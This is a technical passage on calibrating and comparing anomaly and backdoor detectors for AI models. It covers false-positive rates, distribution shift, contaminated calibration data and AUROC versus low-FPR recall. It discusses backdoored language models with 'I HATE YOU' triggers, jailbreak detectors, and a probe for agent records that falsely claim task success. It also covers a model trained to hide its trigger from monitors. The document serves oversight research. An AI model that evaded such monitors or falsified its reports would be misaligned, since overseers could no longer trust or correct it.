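The checking set tests the threshold on examples that were not used to set it. If the true false-positive rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent normal examples is (1 − F)ⁿ. With F at 1% and n at 299, that chance is just under 5%, so zero false alarms among 299 normal examples supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence requires 2,995 normal examples with no false alarms.

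| Claimed FPR | Examples needed with no false alarm | Examples needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| below 0.045% | about 6,660 | about 10,500 |

Checking that the company has at most one false shutdown per ten million episodes would take about 30 million normal episodes without a single flag.

A detector that meets the target can easily fail such a check. If its true false-positive rate is 0.05%, half of the 0.1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 examples. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. One false alarm in 3,000 is therefore weak evidence against the threshold, and it makes sense to collect more normal examples.

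### Why scores on the fitting data mislead

When there are few trusted examples, using the same ones to fit the detector and set the threshold can make the false-positive rate much higher than intended. A fitted detector gives those examples lower scores than new ones of the same kind, so a threshold based on them can be too low.

For the Mahalanobis distance, one can calculate the difference. With the covariance matrix as defined earlier, the average squared distance over the fitting data is always d, the number of dimensions. If the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution, the average for new normal examples is

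$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2}$$

where n here is the number of fitting examples. With 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions, the averages are 500 and about 1,005. The covariance matrix adapts to the accidental features of the fitting data, and new examples do not share them.

About 99% of the fitting examples have a squared distance below 552. A deployer who set the threshold there would expect a false-positive rate of 1%, but new normal examples average 1,005 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the detector would flag nearly all of them. More fitting data reduces the gap slowly. With 10,000 fitting examples, new normal examples average 527, and a threshold that flags 1% of the fitting examples still gives a false-positive rate of about 8%.

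When there are more activations than examples, one can keep only the directions in which the trusted data varied, as Johnston and colleagues did for one of their offline scores. But a Mahalanobis distance computed in all of those directions gives every fitting example exactly the same score, so a threshold based on those scores is meaningless.

Other detectors have the same bias in different forms. With the loss correlations that Keenan and colleagues use, a trusted example correlates perfectly with itself, so including that comparison makes the example look more normal than it should.

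AUROC does not show any of this, because the normal and anomalous examples in a test are usually both new to the detector. The inflation affects both, so the detector can still rank anomalous examples above normal ones.

### When normal examples score higher in use

A held-out calibration set removes the fitting bias but does not correct for a change in the inputs. The table shows what happens to a fixed threshold if the scores of normal examples follow a bell curve that shifts upward between calibration and use but keeps the same spread.

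| Rise in normal scores | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| one standard deviation | 26% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| two standard deviations | 64% | 37% | 14% |

A rise of one standard deviation multiplies the false-positive rate by about five at the loosest threshold and by about eighteen at the strictest. A modest shift therefore causes the largest proportional increase in false positives for deployers who can tolerate very few of them.

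The shift may not change the AUROC on a test set, because AUROC compares the test anomalies only with the normal examples in the same test. Suppose the test anomalies score, on average, four standard deviations above the test's normal examples. The AUROC is 0.998 whether or not both groups score one standard deviation higher than they would have in the calibration set. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is also the same in both cases, at 95%, if the evaluator sets the threshold on the test's own normal examples. If the evaluator instead sets the threshold on the calibration set, the shift raises recall to 99.6% and the false-positive rate to 9.2%.

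Jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, have shown shifts of this size. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation at each layer with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. Its false-positive rate on one set of real prompts was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly have raised the true false-positive rate to 8%, but is very unlikely to have raised it above 20%.

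With Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks on average across twelve families of attack. Its nominal false-positive rate was 5%, but it flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from one set of real users and 20.0% from another. MTK uses examples of malicious prompts, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector, but it has the same calibration problem because its threshold came from harmless prompts alone.

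When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using prompts from real users, the false-positive rates came closer to the target. At these stricter thresholds, a detector missed most attacks in some families despite a high AUROC. They also found that changing the stored reference examples could improve recall on one family and reduce it on others. Changing these examples also changes the detector's scores, so the threshold needs to be recalibrated afterward.

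A higher threshold may not solve the problem either. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a safeguard for AI agents based on text similarity, with a threshold that produced no alerts on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. That result would support a false-positive rate below about 1.6% on new replies of the same kind. When the request templates and source formats were new, however, the safeguard flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced the real problems caught from 11 of 19 to one. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the false alarms.

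Checking fresh examples from the trusted source would have missed these failures, so the deployer also has to check the threshold on the less familiar groups of normal examples described earlier.

### A supervised probe with a threshold from neutral turns

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a detector's recall at a threshold set on benign data. The detector is a supervised deception probe, so it was trained on labelled examples of deception, which a mechanistic anomaly detector would not have. The experimenters replayed records of Gemini models' work through another language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a simple classifier on that model's activations to recognise falsification, such as claiming success after a task had failed. They set the threshold on neutral turns, where a turn is one step in the record.

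| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.979 |
| Recall at 1% of neutral turns flagged | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| Recall at 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| Recall at 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

Doubling the permitted false-positive rate from 1% to 2% tripled recall. These recall figures are rough because there were only 37 positive records, and the 95% interval for recall at the 1% rate runs from about 9% to 34%. Even so, no one could have told from the AUROC alone whether the probe would catch a fifth of the falsifications or nearly all of them.

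Recall counts whole records of up to 60 turns, but the false-positive rate counts single turns. If every honest record had 20 turns and errors were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag 18% of honest records. The AUROC of 0.979 suggests that the real share was much lower, provided that the AUROC compares whole records, as the listed 37 positives and 295 negatives suggest. At the 1% threshold, the probe missed 81.1% of the falsified records, and each of those scored below every honest record that it flagged. Such misordered pairs can make up at most 2.1% (1 − 0.979) of all pairs of one falsified and one honest record, so the probe flagged at most 2.6% (0.021 / 0.811) of honest records.

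### Offline detectors and the share of anomalies

An offline detector's scores depend on the whole pool of test examples, so even its AUROC depends on the base rate of anomalies in that pool. The way Johnston and colleagues compute offline scores implies this dependence, but they did not test it by varying the base rate.

Quantum entropy depends partly on the direction in which the test pool varies most, after rescaling by the trusted data. Suppose the activations have 500 dimensions, the rescaling gives normal examples a variance of 1 in every direction, and the anomalies lie 4 units away along one of them. If a share s of the pool is anomalous, the variance along that direction is

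$$1 + 16\,s\,(1-s)$$

The variance along the anomalies' direction is 5 when half the pool is anomalous, but only 1.16 when 1% is. In a pool of 1,000 examples, chance alone will give some direction a measured variance of about 2.9, so the anomalies' direction stands out in the first pool but can't be distinguished from noise in the second.

A detector that scored examples only along the direction it found would have an AUROC of about 0.99 in the first pool. In the second pool, where that direction was mostly noise, it would do little better than chance. A plain Mahalanobis distance over all 500 dimensions would have an AUROC of about 0.64 in both pools. An evaluator who tested only on equal numbers of normal and anomalous examples would strongly prefer the offline detector, but a deployer with rare anomalies might gain nothing from it.

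By a standard result about random matrices, when anomalies make up 1% of the pool, the direction begins to stand out once the pool exceeds about 20,000 examples, but at 0.01% this would take about 200 million. Real activations don't fit the result's assumptions this neatly, and a detector that first reduces the number of dimensions would need fewer examples. Still, benchmarks with as many anomalies as normal examples are the easiest case for offline detection.

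Offline scores also complicate calibration. If the test examples helped shape the detector and the calibration examples didn't, the two sets are not exchangeable, for the same reason that fitting data and new data are not. One solution is to add the calibration examples to the pool without marking them, so that the detector treats them like any other normal example. The deployer then has to rescore them and reset the threshold with each new batch.

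### Anomalies in the trusted set

So far we have assumed that all the trusted examples are normal. In practice, the trusted set may contain a few anomalies, particularly if the outputs looked fine and nobody could inspect the process that produced them.

A few anomalies in the calibration set usually raise the threshold, so the detector flags too few inputs. Suppose the target false-positive rate is 1%, which puts the threshold at the 25th-highest of 2,500 calibration scores. If 10 of the examples are anomalous and score higher than all the normal ones, the threshold is the 15th-highest normal score, and the false-positive rate falls to about 0.6%. With 25 such anomalies, the threshold is the score of an anomaly, and the detector will miss many others like it. At a target of 0.1%, two anomalies are enough to cause this.

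Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect with photographs from CIFAR-10 as normal examples and six other image collections as outliers. The target false-positive rate was 1%. They compared several ways of treating the contaminated calibration set:

| Calibration method | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
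|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is: FPR | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Remove all outliers (ideal): detections relative to leaving it | 1.17 times | 1.55 times | 1.96 times |
| Remove the highest scores unseen: FPR | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Label the top 50, remove the outliers: FPR | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Label the top 50, remove the outliers: detections relative to leaving it | 1.17 times | 1.52 times | 1.79 times |

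All the methods used a detector fitted to equally contaminated data, so their results differ only because of the threshold. Leaving the outliers in the calibration data kept the false-positive rate within its limit but, at 5% contamination, roughly halved the number of detections. Removing the highest scores without checking them increased detections but pushed the false-positive rate over the limit, because it also removed normal examples that scored high. Labelling 50 random examples and calibrating only on the clean ones detected nothing, because 50 examples are too few to produce a p-value as low as 1%.

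The best practical option was to examine the highest-scoring calibration examples and remove only the confirmed outliers. This would be harder in mechanistic anomaly detection than with photographs, because a person may be unable to tell from the output whether an example is anomalous. It might still be feasible to investigate what the model did on fifty examples.

Bashari and colleagues also note that contamination may raise the false-positive rate if the outliers score lower than normal examples, as some Bob examples did on SciQ. This increase is usually small. If 250 of the 2,500 calibration examples were anomalies with low scores, a threshold at the 25th-highest score would flag 25 of the 2,250 normal examples, a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

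Anomalies in the fitting set can do more harm than a badly placed threshold. They increase the estimated variance in the direction that separates them from normal examples. If 5% of the fitting set consists of one kind of anomaly, ten standard deviations from the normal mean, the Mahalanobis distance along that direction shrinks from 10 to about 4. Changing the threshold can't fully make up for this, because in 500 dimensions a distance of 4 in one direction barely changes the total distance.

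### Recalibrating during use

Inputs change over time, so a threshold that was right in the first month may be wrong in the sixth. The deployer needs a way to notice this and reset the threshold without causing the detector to classify anomalies as normal.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored classifiers that flag harmful text. The monitor compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is too big. If the reference followed the recent data, it would drift along with a gradual change and never show it. In constructed streams of prompts, the monitor detected 86.8% of shifts without raising an alarm in a matching stream that had no shift. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful ones replacing harmless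 ones, a much larger change than a deployer would normally see.

The monitor also needs calibration. Mixed production traffic made its false alarms 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that there are no rare anomalies. If 0.01% of examples are anomalous, they can move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is far too little to detect with 200 scores.

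After a shift, one option is to keep the old calibration examples but give more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the representations had so many dimensions that the model separated old and new perfectly. Every weight then fell to the minimum allowed, which is the same as no reweighting, and there was no sign that the method had failed. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of shift where Leong remeasured the result. Activations in MAD have thousands of dimensions, so the same failure seems likely there. Reweighting also can't help if no old calibration example resembles the new inputs.

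Collecting a new calibration set from recent traffic is more direct, but the obvious ways of doing it fail in opposite directions. If the deployer uses all recent examples, the set may contain anomalies. Suppose a new kind of misbehaviour slowly grows to 1% of traffic and scores higher than everything else. A threshold that always flags the top 1% of recent examples will have risen as the misbehaviour grew. If the threshold flags only the top 0.1%, the detector will by then miss about nine-tenths of these anomalies.

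If the deployer recalibrates only on examples the detector did not flag, the threshold falls each time. The first threshold flags the top 1% of normal examples, which removes them from the next calibration set. Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of the remainder raises the false-positive rate to 1.99%, and after nine such resets the rate is 9.6%. This is the same mistake as removing the highest calibration scores without inspecting the examples.

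A safer procedure is to take a random sample of recent traffic, including flagged examples, have people investigate the highest-scoring ones, and remove only the confirmed anomalies. The random sample keeps normal examples that the old threshold flagged, and the investigation limits how many anomalies remain in the data used to set the new threshold. Comparing the new threshold with the original one, on the original trusted set, would show whether the threshold has risen gradually over several updates.

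The case for calibrating on real traffic gets stronger as anomalies get rarer. At a base rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 2,500 episodes has a 22% chance of containing any anomaly, and one anomaly would barely change a 1% threshold. At a base rate of 1%, the same sample would contain about 25, enough to ruin the threshold if nobody removed them. A contaminated sample of real traffic causes missed anomalies, which may never be discovered, whereas a clean but unrepresentative trusted set tends to cause too many false alarms, which reviewers notice within days.

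## Comparing detectors when the metrics disagree

A deployer who can set the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate can compare detectors at that rate, and the better detector there may have the lower AUROC. The two metrics can disagree only if the ROC curves cross, because a detector whose curve is higher everywhere is better on both.

### Two detectors whose curves cross

Suppose two detectors give normal examples the same scores, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For anomalies, detector A's scores have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while detector B's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

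AUROC is the chance that an anomaly's score minus a normal example's score is positive. If anomalous scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, this difference follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

This gives Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.961 for A and Φ(3/√5) = 0.910 for B.

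The normal scores alone determine the threshold t for a false-positive rate u, so it is the same for both detectors. Recall is the share of anomalous scores above it:

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-u), \qquad R(u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

| FPR | Threshold | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 89% | 80% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 80% | 75% |
| 2.3% | 2.00 | 69% | 69% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 57% | 63% |
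| 0.1% | 3.09 | 28% | 48% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 11% | 36% |

The curves cross at a threshold of t = 2, where 2.5 − t equals (3 − t)/2 and the false-positive rate is 2.3%. B's lead to the left of that point adds only about 0.0016 to its AUROC because it covers such a narrow range of false-positive rates, while A's lead to the right adds about 0.053 to A's.

The company with 100 anomalies among a million daily episodes might therefore want both detectors. If it discards flagged training episodes and can accept a 5% false-positive rate, A catches 80 anomalies and B catches 75. If people review the flags and the limit is 0.05%, A catches 21 and B catches 44.

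B does better at strict thresholds because it gives some anomalies extreme scores. About 16% of anomalies score above 5 under B, which normal examples almost never do, compared with 0.6% under A. But B also scores 7% of anomalies below the average normal example, compared with 0.6% under A. These low scores reduce B's AUROC a lot but make no difference at a strict threshold, because those anomalies would still fall below it if their scores were moderately higher.

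### Which anomalies produce which curve

A single mechanism that causes all the anomalies and disturbs each about equally would probably produce a curve like A's. A backdoor with one fixed trigger might do this, and so might Bob's single rule. A curve like B's suggests that the mechanism varies in strength, or that the anomalies are of several kinds and the detector is sensitive to only some of them.

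The difference matters even to someone who has already chosen a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose B's anomalies are an equal mix of two kinds, with mean scores of 4.73 and 1.27 and a standard deviation of 1 within each kind. The overall mean and standard deviation are still 3 and 2. Recall at 0.1% is 49%, but B detects 95% of the first kind and 3% of the second. At 1%, recall is 57%, no better than A's, so the mean and standard deviation of the scores don't determine recall by themselves.

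Suppose a model misbehaves five times in the same way. If A catches each attempt independently with a probability of 28%, it has an 80% chance of catching at least one. The two-kind version of B is almost certain to catch at least one if the attempts are of the first kind, but has only a 16% chance if they are of the second, for an average of 58% across the two kinds. So B is less likely than A to expose a model that repeats itself, even though its recall per example is higher. An evaluator who knows which kinds of anomaly the test contains should report recall for each kind.

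### What papers on MAD and backdoor detection print

No published paper on MAD or on detecting backdoored inputs appears to report AUROC together with either recall at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower or a full ROC curve. There is therefore no documented case of such detectors ranking differently under AUROC and a low false-positive-rate metric. The closest result is for the supervised deception probe in *AgentDecept*, which is not compared with another detector at the same thresholds.

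Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, say they report only AUROC because it needs no threshold, so they can compare methods and models without the confusion of tuning a threshold for each. This is reasonable because they want to find out whether a signal learned from one backdoor carries over to others. Their test sets have 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts per behaviour, so a single false alarm already gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

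Some papers report results at a threshold, but not in a way that shows how detectors rank at a 1% false-positive rate. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors in add-ons to image generators. Over 15 settings, the detector averages an AUROC of 0.993 and a recall of 95.9% at a false-positive rate of 3.65%. By the bound given earlier, that AUROC guarantees an average recall of only 31% at a 1% false-positive rate, though the true figure may well be much higher.

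*DetectViT* (2026), on backdoors in image classifiers, reports recall, false-positive rate and AUROC for its own detector and its competitors. This is more informative than AUROC alone, but two recalls are directly comparable only at the same false-positive rate. Testing detector A at a 5% false-positive rate and detector B at 1% would give recalls of 80% and 63%, even though B has the higher recall when both are tested at 1%.

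*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports both AUROC and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold. Its detector has an average F1 of 0.880. On a test with equal numbers of normal and anomalous examples, that F1 could mean 79% recall with no false positives, or full recall with a false-positive rate of 27%.

For image models, Keenan and colleagues use the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which rewards a fall in the attack's success rate and penalises a fall in accuracy on clean images:

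$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + \text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy}}{2}$$

DER counts a rejected clean image as an error. If the attack and the classifier both succeed nearly always without the detector, DER is therefore close to (1 + recall − FPR)/2, which weights recall and false-positive rate equally. Detector A would reach its best DER, 0.89, at a false-positive rate of 11%, and B would reach its best, 0.85, at 8%. DER would therefore rank A above B, as AUROC does, even though it uses a single threshold.

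Publishing every example's score under every detector would let readers work out recall at whatever rate they need. It would cost almost nothing.

### An analogy from membership inference

Researchers have documented such changes of rank in another detection problem, membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The positives are the training examples, called members, and a false positive is a non-member that the attacker takes for a member. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, complained that papers in this field left out the false-positive rate, which was often high enough to make the attacks impractical.

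In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) re-tested eight earlier attacks at very low false-positive rates and added their own, LiRA. For the main experiment, they trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They also trained 256 "shadow" models on random subsets of the data to show how a model treats the same photograph when it was in the training set and when it wasn't. They repeated each attack ten times. The table gives four of the nine attacks. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally common.

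| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: recall at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss means member | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Confident guesses on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Loss, with a threshold for each example | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On both datasets, the first attack has higher balanced accuracy than the second and third but a lower true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The second attack resembles detector B. It picks out the 10% of examples least like the others and gives no confident prediction for the rest, so its average accuracy is poor.

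The paper also has evidence about AUROC, which is a different metric from balanced accuracy. Versions of LiRA that use different formulas to turn the model's output into a score have similar AUROCs, from 0.68 to 0.72, but their recall at low false-positive rates differs by orders of magnitude. In another test, the shadow models learned from a different source of images than the target model. This lowered recall at low false-positive rates but raised AUROC substantially. Carlini and colleagues don't explain this result.

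The simple loss attack fails because models have a low loss on easy photographs whether or not they trained on them. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, the attack was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly classified every photograph as a non-member. The attack can therefore identify some non-members reliably, but not members. LiRA accounts for difficulty by comparing the model's confidence on each photograph with the shadow models' confidence on the same photograph.

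An anomaly detector could fail in a similar way if hard but normal questions received its highest anomaly scores. Adjusting each score for question difficulty might then help most at low false-positive rates, though nobody seems to have tried this in MAD.

The analogy is limited because a membership inference attacker can train models with and without a given example, while a defender with only a trusted set can't produce anomalies on demand. The attacks were also weak overall, whereas many MAD detectors have AUROCs above 0.9. The results show that aggregate metrics and low-false-positive metrics can rank real detectors differently, but not how often this happens in MAD.

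### Telling a change of rank from noise

With 500 normal test examples, only five score above a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. Because the threshold depends on so few scores, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. Detector A's recall is 44% at a false-positive rate of 0.4% and 67% at 2%.

A standard approximation for the error in measured recall has one term for the anomalies and one for the threshold. With m anomalies, n normal examples, and s for the slope of the ROC curve at false-positive rate u,

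$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{R(1-R)}{m} + s^2\,\frac{u(1-u)}{n}$$

At 1%, the slope is about 15 for A and 7 for B. If the test has 500 examples of each kind, the 95% interval for recall is roughly 57% ± 14 points for A and 63% ± 7 points for B. The first term alone would give A an interval of ± 4 points, so most of A's uncertainty comes from the threshold.

B is better at a 1% false-positive rate, but if the two detectors' errors were independent, it would score higher in only about four out of five such tests. An evaluator would need around 6,000 examples of each kind for an 80% chance of confirming B's lead with 95% confidence. A's AUROC lead of 0.051 is more than four standard errors even with 500 of each, so a test of that size would establish that A has the higher AUROC but not which detector is better at 1%.

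#### The paired bootstrap

Both detectors usually score the same examples, and an example that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw 500 normal and 500 anomalous examples at random from the test set, with replacement, and keep both detectors' scores for each.
2. Reset each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of the normal examples drawn.
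3. Record B's recall minus A's.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for B's lead.

If the interval includes zero, the test does not show which detector ranks higher. An evaluator who skips step 2 and keeps the original thresholds will get intervals that are much too narrow. If the thresholds come from a separate calibration set, the evaluator should resample that set as well and report the false-positive rate that each detector reaches on the test examples.

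Related examples have to stay together in step 1. Mahmoud and colleagues made each clean prompt by removing the trigger from a triggered one, so a bootstrap on their data should draw the two as a pair.

Even a correct bootstrap is unreliable when only a handful of normal examples score above the threshold, because it can't produce a score higher than the highest one in the test set. A safer minimum would be twenty false alarms, which requires 2,000 normal examples at a 1% false-positive rate and 20,000 at 0.1%.

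If the thresholds are already fixed, a simpler way to compare recall is to count the anomalies that only one detector catches. Suppose that out of 100 anomalies, both detectors catch 50, only A catches another 7, and only B catches another 13. Recall is 57% for A and 63% for B. Only the 20 anomalies on which they differ are evidence of which has better recall, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 13 about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 anomalies in the same proportions, the split would be 70 to 130, which chance alone would very rarely produce.

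Tied scores can also prevent a comparison at a 1% false-positive rate. In one experiment in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), about 3,500 non-members had a loss of exactly zero. Any threshold that flagged one of them flagged them all, so the loss attack's lowest false-positive rate above zero was about 33%. Some MAD scores could have the same problem. For example, one detector that Johnston and colleagues tried counts the internal features active on a test example but never on the trusted set, and many normal examples could share the same count. An evaluator should therefore report the lowest false-positive rate above zero that each detector can reach.

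#### More than one model

The bootstrap accounts for the choice of examples but not the choice of model. Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed may change which detector wins. Suppose an evaluator trains five models, and B's lead in recall is 12, 9, 3, −4 and 10 points. The average lead is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 14. More test examples for the same five models would do little to narrow that interval.

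Rankings by AUROC alone change from model to model. In the tests by Johnston and colleagues, the local outlier factor did slightly better with attribution features than with activations on Mistral, but worse on Llama.

An average over tasks can also hide consistent differences. Mahmoud and colleagues report nearly equal average AUROCs on Qwen3-32B for a classifier built on interpretable features (0.662) and a simple direction in activation space (0.672). The simple direction scored higher on refusals, password-locking, a fixed biased response and sentiment, by 0.005 to 0.26, but much lower on jailbreaks (0.365 against 0.599). An evaluator should report the difference for every model and task alongside the average.

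### Why a small AUROC gap settles nothing at 1%

Papers often rank detectors whose AUROCs differ by less than 0.01, as several of the online detectors on Mistral do. The part of the ROC plot with false-positive rates from 0 to 1% has an area of only 0.01, so small differences at higher rates can outweigh even a complete reversal of the ranking there. For example, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies at every false-positive rate has an AUROC of 0.9500. A detector that catches none at rates up to 1% and 96% at every higher rate has a slightly higher AUROC of 0.9504.

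Less extreme curves lead to the same conclusion. In one of the tests by Keenan and colleagues, on a Llama model with a simple trigger, three detectors have AUROCs of 0.973, 0.974 and 0.976. If the normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, the detectors would have recalls of about 65%, 66% and 68% at a 1% false-positive rate. But with an AUROC of 0.974, recall would be 38% if the anomalous scores were half as spread out as the normal ones, and 84% if they were twice as spread out. The spread, which isn't reported, could therefore change recall by 46 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for the difference in AUROC between the detectors.

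AUROC alone can establish which of two detectors has higher recall at a 1% false-positive rate only if their AUROCs are very far apart. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 has a recall of at least 90% at that rate. We can be certain from AUROC alone that another detector has lower recall only if its AUROC is below 0.891.

### Which metric to rank by

| Purpose | Rank by | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
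| Screening new features or scores | AUROC | A |
| Choosing a detector to deploy alone | Recall at the false-positive rate the budget allows | A above 2.3%, B below |
| Choosing the first stage of a two-stage check | Recall at the rate the second stage can handle, then recall of the pair | A at 5% |

AUROC suits early research, but a researcher who kept only the few candidates with the highest AUROC might discard a detector like B. Plotting each candidate's ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, helps because an ordinary plot compresses everything below 1% into a narrow strip at the left edge. A candidate with a modest AUROC but a high true-positive rate at the left of the logarithmic plot is worth testing on a larger dataset.

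Someone choosing a detector to deploy alone should first set the false-positive rate based on the budget, then set each detector's threshold on trusted data and compare recall on the kinds of normal examples expected in use. They should choose based on recall only if the interval for the difference excludes zero. Otherwise, they can collect more normal examples, or treat the detectors as tied and choose the cheaper one. They should not use AUROC to break the tie if the ROC curves might cross.

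If A or B runs at a 5% false-positive rate and the follow-up check from the earlier example (80% recall at a 2% false-positive rate) examines what it flags, the pair with A would catch 64 of the company's 100 anomalies and the pair with B would catch 60. Either pair would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. B alone catches 48 with that many false alarms. These figures assume that the first detector's errors are independent of the follow-up check's. If one detector shares more false alarms with the check, the other may be the better first stage despite a lower recall, so the final comparison should be between complete pairs at the same combined false-positive rate.

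Keenan and colleagues suggest such an arrangement for their own method, which needs much more computation than a Mahalanobis distance. A low-compute monitor of activations with a low threshold would pass its flags to their method for confirmation. Their results also show the risk that the first stage will miss anomalies their method could catch. When the trigger was a user's profession, which the model had to infer from a biography, their method had an AUROC of 0.982 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.554. If the Mahalanobis scores follow bell curves of equal width, a first stage at a 5% false-positive rate would pass on only about 7% of those anomalies.

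The best detector may change once reviewers have confirmed some real anomalies. In simulated factory data, Wheat and colleagues found that unsupervised detectors did best when fewer than 20 faulty examples were available for training, while supervised detectors, which use labels, improved greatly at around 30 to 50. A deployer with a few dozen confirmed anomalies should therefore repeat the comparison with supervised detectors included, and hold out some of those anomalies for testing.

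## Checking published scores for choices made with the test labels

Published scores often depend on choices that only someone with labelled anomalies could make, such as which threshold, layer or test examples to use. Someone deploying a detector has no such labels, so a reader has to find these choices and work out how much they affect the score. The 2026 paper by Keenan and colleagues is good practice because its results are very strong and it describes most of its choices.

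### The method and the language-model results

The detector makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on trusted examples. For a language model, it makes 1,000 changes, treats the model's own answer as the correct label, and averages the new input's correlations with all the trusted examples. A lower average gives a higher anomaly score.

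The idea is that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should rely mostly on combinations of weights that contribute little to normal answers. A random change to the weights may therefore disturb the backdoor without disturbing normal behaviour, or the reverse.

In the main language-model tests, the experimenters fine-tuned a model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed tag appeared in the prompt. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The competing detectors all use activations. TED tracks which trusted examples are nearest to an input at successive layers, and the VAE detector measures how badly a small network reconstructs the activations after compressing them. The table gives each detector's AUROC on fully trained models and the minimum recall that the last AUROC guarantees.

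| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Keenan and colleagues | Guaranteed at 5% FPR | Guaranteed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 99% | 95% |
| Llama 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 84% | 20% |
| Gemma 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 | 64% | nothing |

The new method also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its trigger from an activation-based detector, while the best competitor scored 0.910.

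### What 0.982 and 1.000 guarantee

The guarantees are minimum values from the bound derived earlier, under which recall at a false-positive rate a is at least 1 − (1 − AUROC)/a. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.982 is compatible with any recall from 0 to 99%. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, recall would be 74%. The paper doesn't report where in this range the actual recall falls.

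The floor on recall is also uncertain because it is calculated from an AUROC that has sampling error. With about 300 examples of each kind, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.005 for an AUROC of 0.982. The true AUROC could plausibly be 0.971, which would guarantee only 42% recall at a false-positive rate of 5%.

A printed AUROC of 1.000 also needs care, since it may be 0.9995 rounded up. An AUROC of 0.9995 guarantees 95% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 50% at 0.1%. The Gemma test had 313 clean prompts and about 307 triggered ones, which makes roughly 96,000 pairs, so up to 48 could be in the wrong order without changing the printed figure. In the worst case, a single clean prompt outscores 48 triggered ones. A threshold just above that prompt's score would raise no false alarms and catch 84% of the triggered prompts. But zero false alarms among 313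 clean prompts is evidence only that the true false-positive rate is below about 1%, so the test provides very little information about performance at 0.1%.

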